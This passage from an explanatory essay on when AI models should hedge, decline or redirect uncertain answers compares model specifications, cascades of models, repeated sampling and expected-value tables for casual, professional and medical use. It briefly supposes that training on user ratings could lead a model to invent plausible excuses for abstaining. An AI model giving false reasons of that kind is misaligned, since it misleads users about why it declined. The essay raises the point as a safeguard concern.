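An earlier version of the Model Spec was more specific, listing "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, along with stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate, according to Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Avoiding factual errors was a user-level rule, which is stronger than a guideline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that guidelines in the new version are still weak defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. If a hedging rule is a guideline,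 a request for one-word answers could remove the hedges.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec asks the model to cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request where it can and to ask for clarification where it needs to. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style guidance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that users' preferences should now shape style more. Developers will have to stop those preferences from removing honest hedges, since the ratings Nahar and colleagues collected suggest that many users would prefer an answer to an admission of doubt.

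Anthropic sets out its aims for Claude in a document called a constitution. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules, whereas he says the constitution emphasises character and virtue. Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI acknowledges, in a passage that KIberblick quotes, that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Alternatives to a bare "I don't know"

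**Naming what is missing.** Yona and colleagues point out that a single confidence score doesn't show why a model is unsure. A user who reads "It depends on what you meant by X" can supply the missing detail, while one who reads "I do not recall X" knows to look elsewhere. Abstain-R1 trained a model to explain what was missing, but models rarely ask for missing information without such training. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the puzzle instructions with images of the board, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 asked twice as often on turns where the recorded AI had chosen the wrong piece (22.3% against 11.1%), so its questions at least tended to come when they were useful.

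The reason a model gives for abstaining also has to be true. Nahar and colleagues assigned the explanations in their experiment without regard to any real search, and participants still liked the rare abstentions better when they came with an explanation. Training a model on user ratings could therefore teach it to invent plausible excuses. One safeguard is to let the model say that its sources conflict only when a search has returned conflicting sources.

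A model that is unsure of an answer can still point the user to a source, as in "I'm not sure of the dose for a child, but the leaflet in the package lists it." Nahar and colleagues cite work by Wester and colleagues, who found that people reacted better to informative or redirecting replies than to brief denials. The model should be more confident about the source than about the answer, or it will replace one doubtful claim with another.

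A model that has a search tool and is only 60% confident in an answer has good reason to search. Yona and colleagues argue that search makes it more important for a model to recognize its own uncertainty. A model that can't may look up facts it already knows and fail to look up those it doesn't. It also has no good way to weigh a retrieved passage against its own belief when the two conflict. Models that can search still need to decline some questions, and in the Minecraft tests, extra searches led them to answer more of the questions they should have declined.

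**Asking another model.** Mohamadi and colleagues used their separately trained mathematics models as a cascade. The most cautious model, trained at λ = 10, gets the question first. If it declines, the question goes to the models trained at λ = 5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn, and the user sees the first answer.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained at λ = 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 1 |
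| Model trained at λ = 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 1 |
| Cascade without the λ = 0 model | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 |
| Full cascade | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 |
| Majority vote over 16 answers, λ = 0 model | 91.1% | at most 9% | almost none | 16 |

The full cascade gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the λ = 0 model, and uses about half a query more per question. Majority voting does better still, but uses ten times as many queries.

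Adding the λ = 0 model to the end of the cascade turns 4.5 points of abstentions into 1.4 points of correct answers and 3.1 points of wrong ones. That improves the score only if λ is below about 0.46. When all four of the more cautious models decline, the system should usually decline too. Without the λ = 0 model, the cascade gives only 0.9 points more correct answers and 0.6 points more wrong ones than the λ = 1 model alone.

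A simpler method is to ask the same model again whenever it declines. On logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised the λ = 1 model's correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut its abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%. Wrong or unusable replies rose from 3% to 7%. About 79% of the newly answered puzzles were correct, so the extra attempts are worthwhile up to a λ of about 3.75. On competition mathematics, allowing up to 16 attempts raised correct answers from 87.6% to 90.3%, using 1.43 queries on average.

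Repeated attempts can undo the caution a developer has trained into a model. If a model declines a question nine times out of ten, the chance that it answers at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A developer who needs a strict threshold should limit the number of attempts, or show an answer only if several attempts agree on it.

When a model abstains, the question can also go to a person. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that this could be far more valuable than passing the question between models, but they did not test this idea.

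### The same answer in three settings

Whether to state a 60%-confident answer plainly, hedge it or decline depends on how much the reader gains or loses from each outcome. Assume a reader gains 1 point from relying on a correct answer, loses λ points from relying on a wrong one, and scores 0 if they ignore the answer or don't receive one. Checking an answer always reveals whether it is right, but the reader loses 0.2 points by doing so.

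A reader who relies on the answer without checking it scores 0.6 − 0.4λ on average. A reader who checks it relies on it only when it is right, so scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 whatever the penalty. The penalties below for casual and high-stakes use are those Mohamadi and colleagues suggest for homework help and medical diagnosis. The penalty for professional use is an assumption.

| Use | λ | Reader relies on it unchecked | Reader checks it | Model declines | A hedge beats declining if |
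|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 1 | +0.2 | +0.4 | 0 | anyone relies on the answer or checks it |
| Professional | 3 | −0.6 | +0.4 | 0 | more than 1.5 readers check for each who relies on it unchecked |
| High-stakes | 100 | −39.4 | +0.4 | 0 | about 99 readers check for each who relies on it unchecked |

When someone casually asks when a film came out, declining is the worst choice, because even a reader who believes a plain answer gains 0.2 points on average. Compared with a plain answer, a hedge gains 0.2 points for every reader it prompts to check and loses 0.2 for every reader it prompts to ignore the answer. A short hedge such as "I think it was 1994" is a sensible default because it is honest and gives readers little reason to ignore the answer. If λ is below 0.5, checking loses more points than it saves, so a plain answer scores at least as well, though a developer may still prefer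 the short hedge for its honesty.

**Professional use.** Suppose a lawyer asks for a filing deadline. A plain answer loses 0.6 points on average, so the model should not give one. A hedge is better than declining if more than 60% of the readers who use the answer check it first. The hedge should make checking easy: "I believe it's 30 days, but I'm not certain. The court's rules of procedure will confirm it." If the developer finds that users paste such answers straight into their documents, the model should leave out the number and give only the source.

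**High-stakes use.** Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum dose of a drug and the model is unsure of it. One reader who relies on the answer without checking it cancels the benefit to about 99 who check, so a hedge would have to make almost every reader check. Nothing in the reader experiments suggests that a hedge can do this. In the puzzle experiment, participants accepted a third of the wrong moves that came with a hedge. The model should withhold the figure, say what it is unsure of, and refer the nurse to a pharmacist or an official reference.

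Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models of 2025 and found that they typically declined less than 1% of questions, even when the prompt stated penalties of up to 100. The developer should therefore build this rule into the system around the model.

That system could also check the answer, for example against a drug database, and show it only if the check confirms it. The 0.4-point gain would then no longer depend on what readers do. But if the check wrongly confirmed one in every hundred wrong answers, the expected loss would be 0.4 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.4 points, which would cancel the gain.
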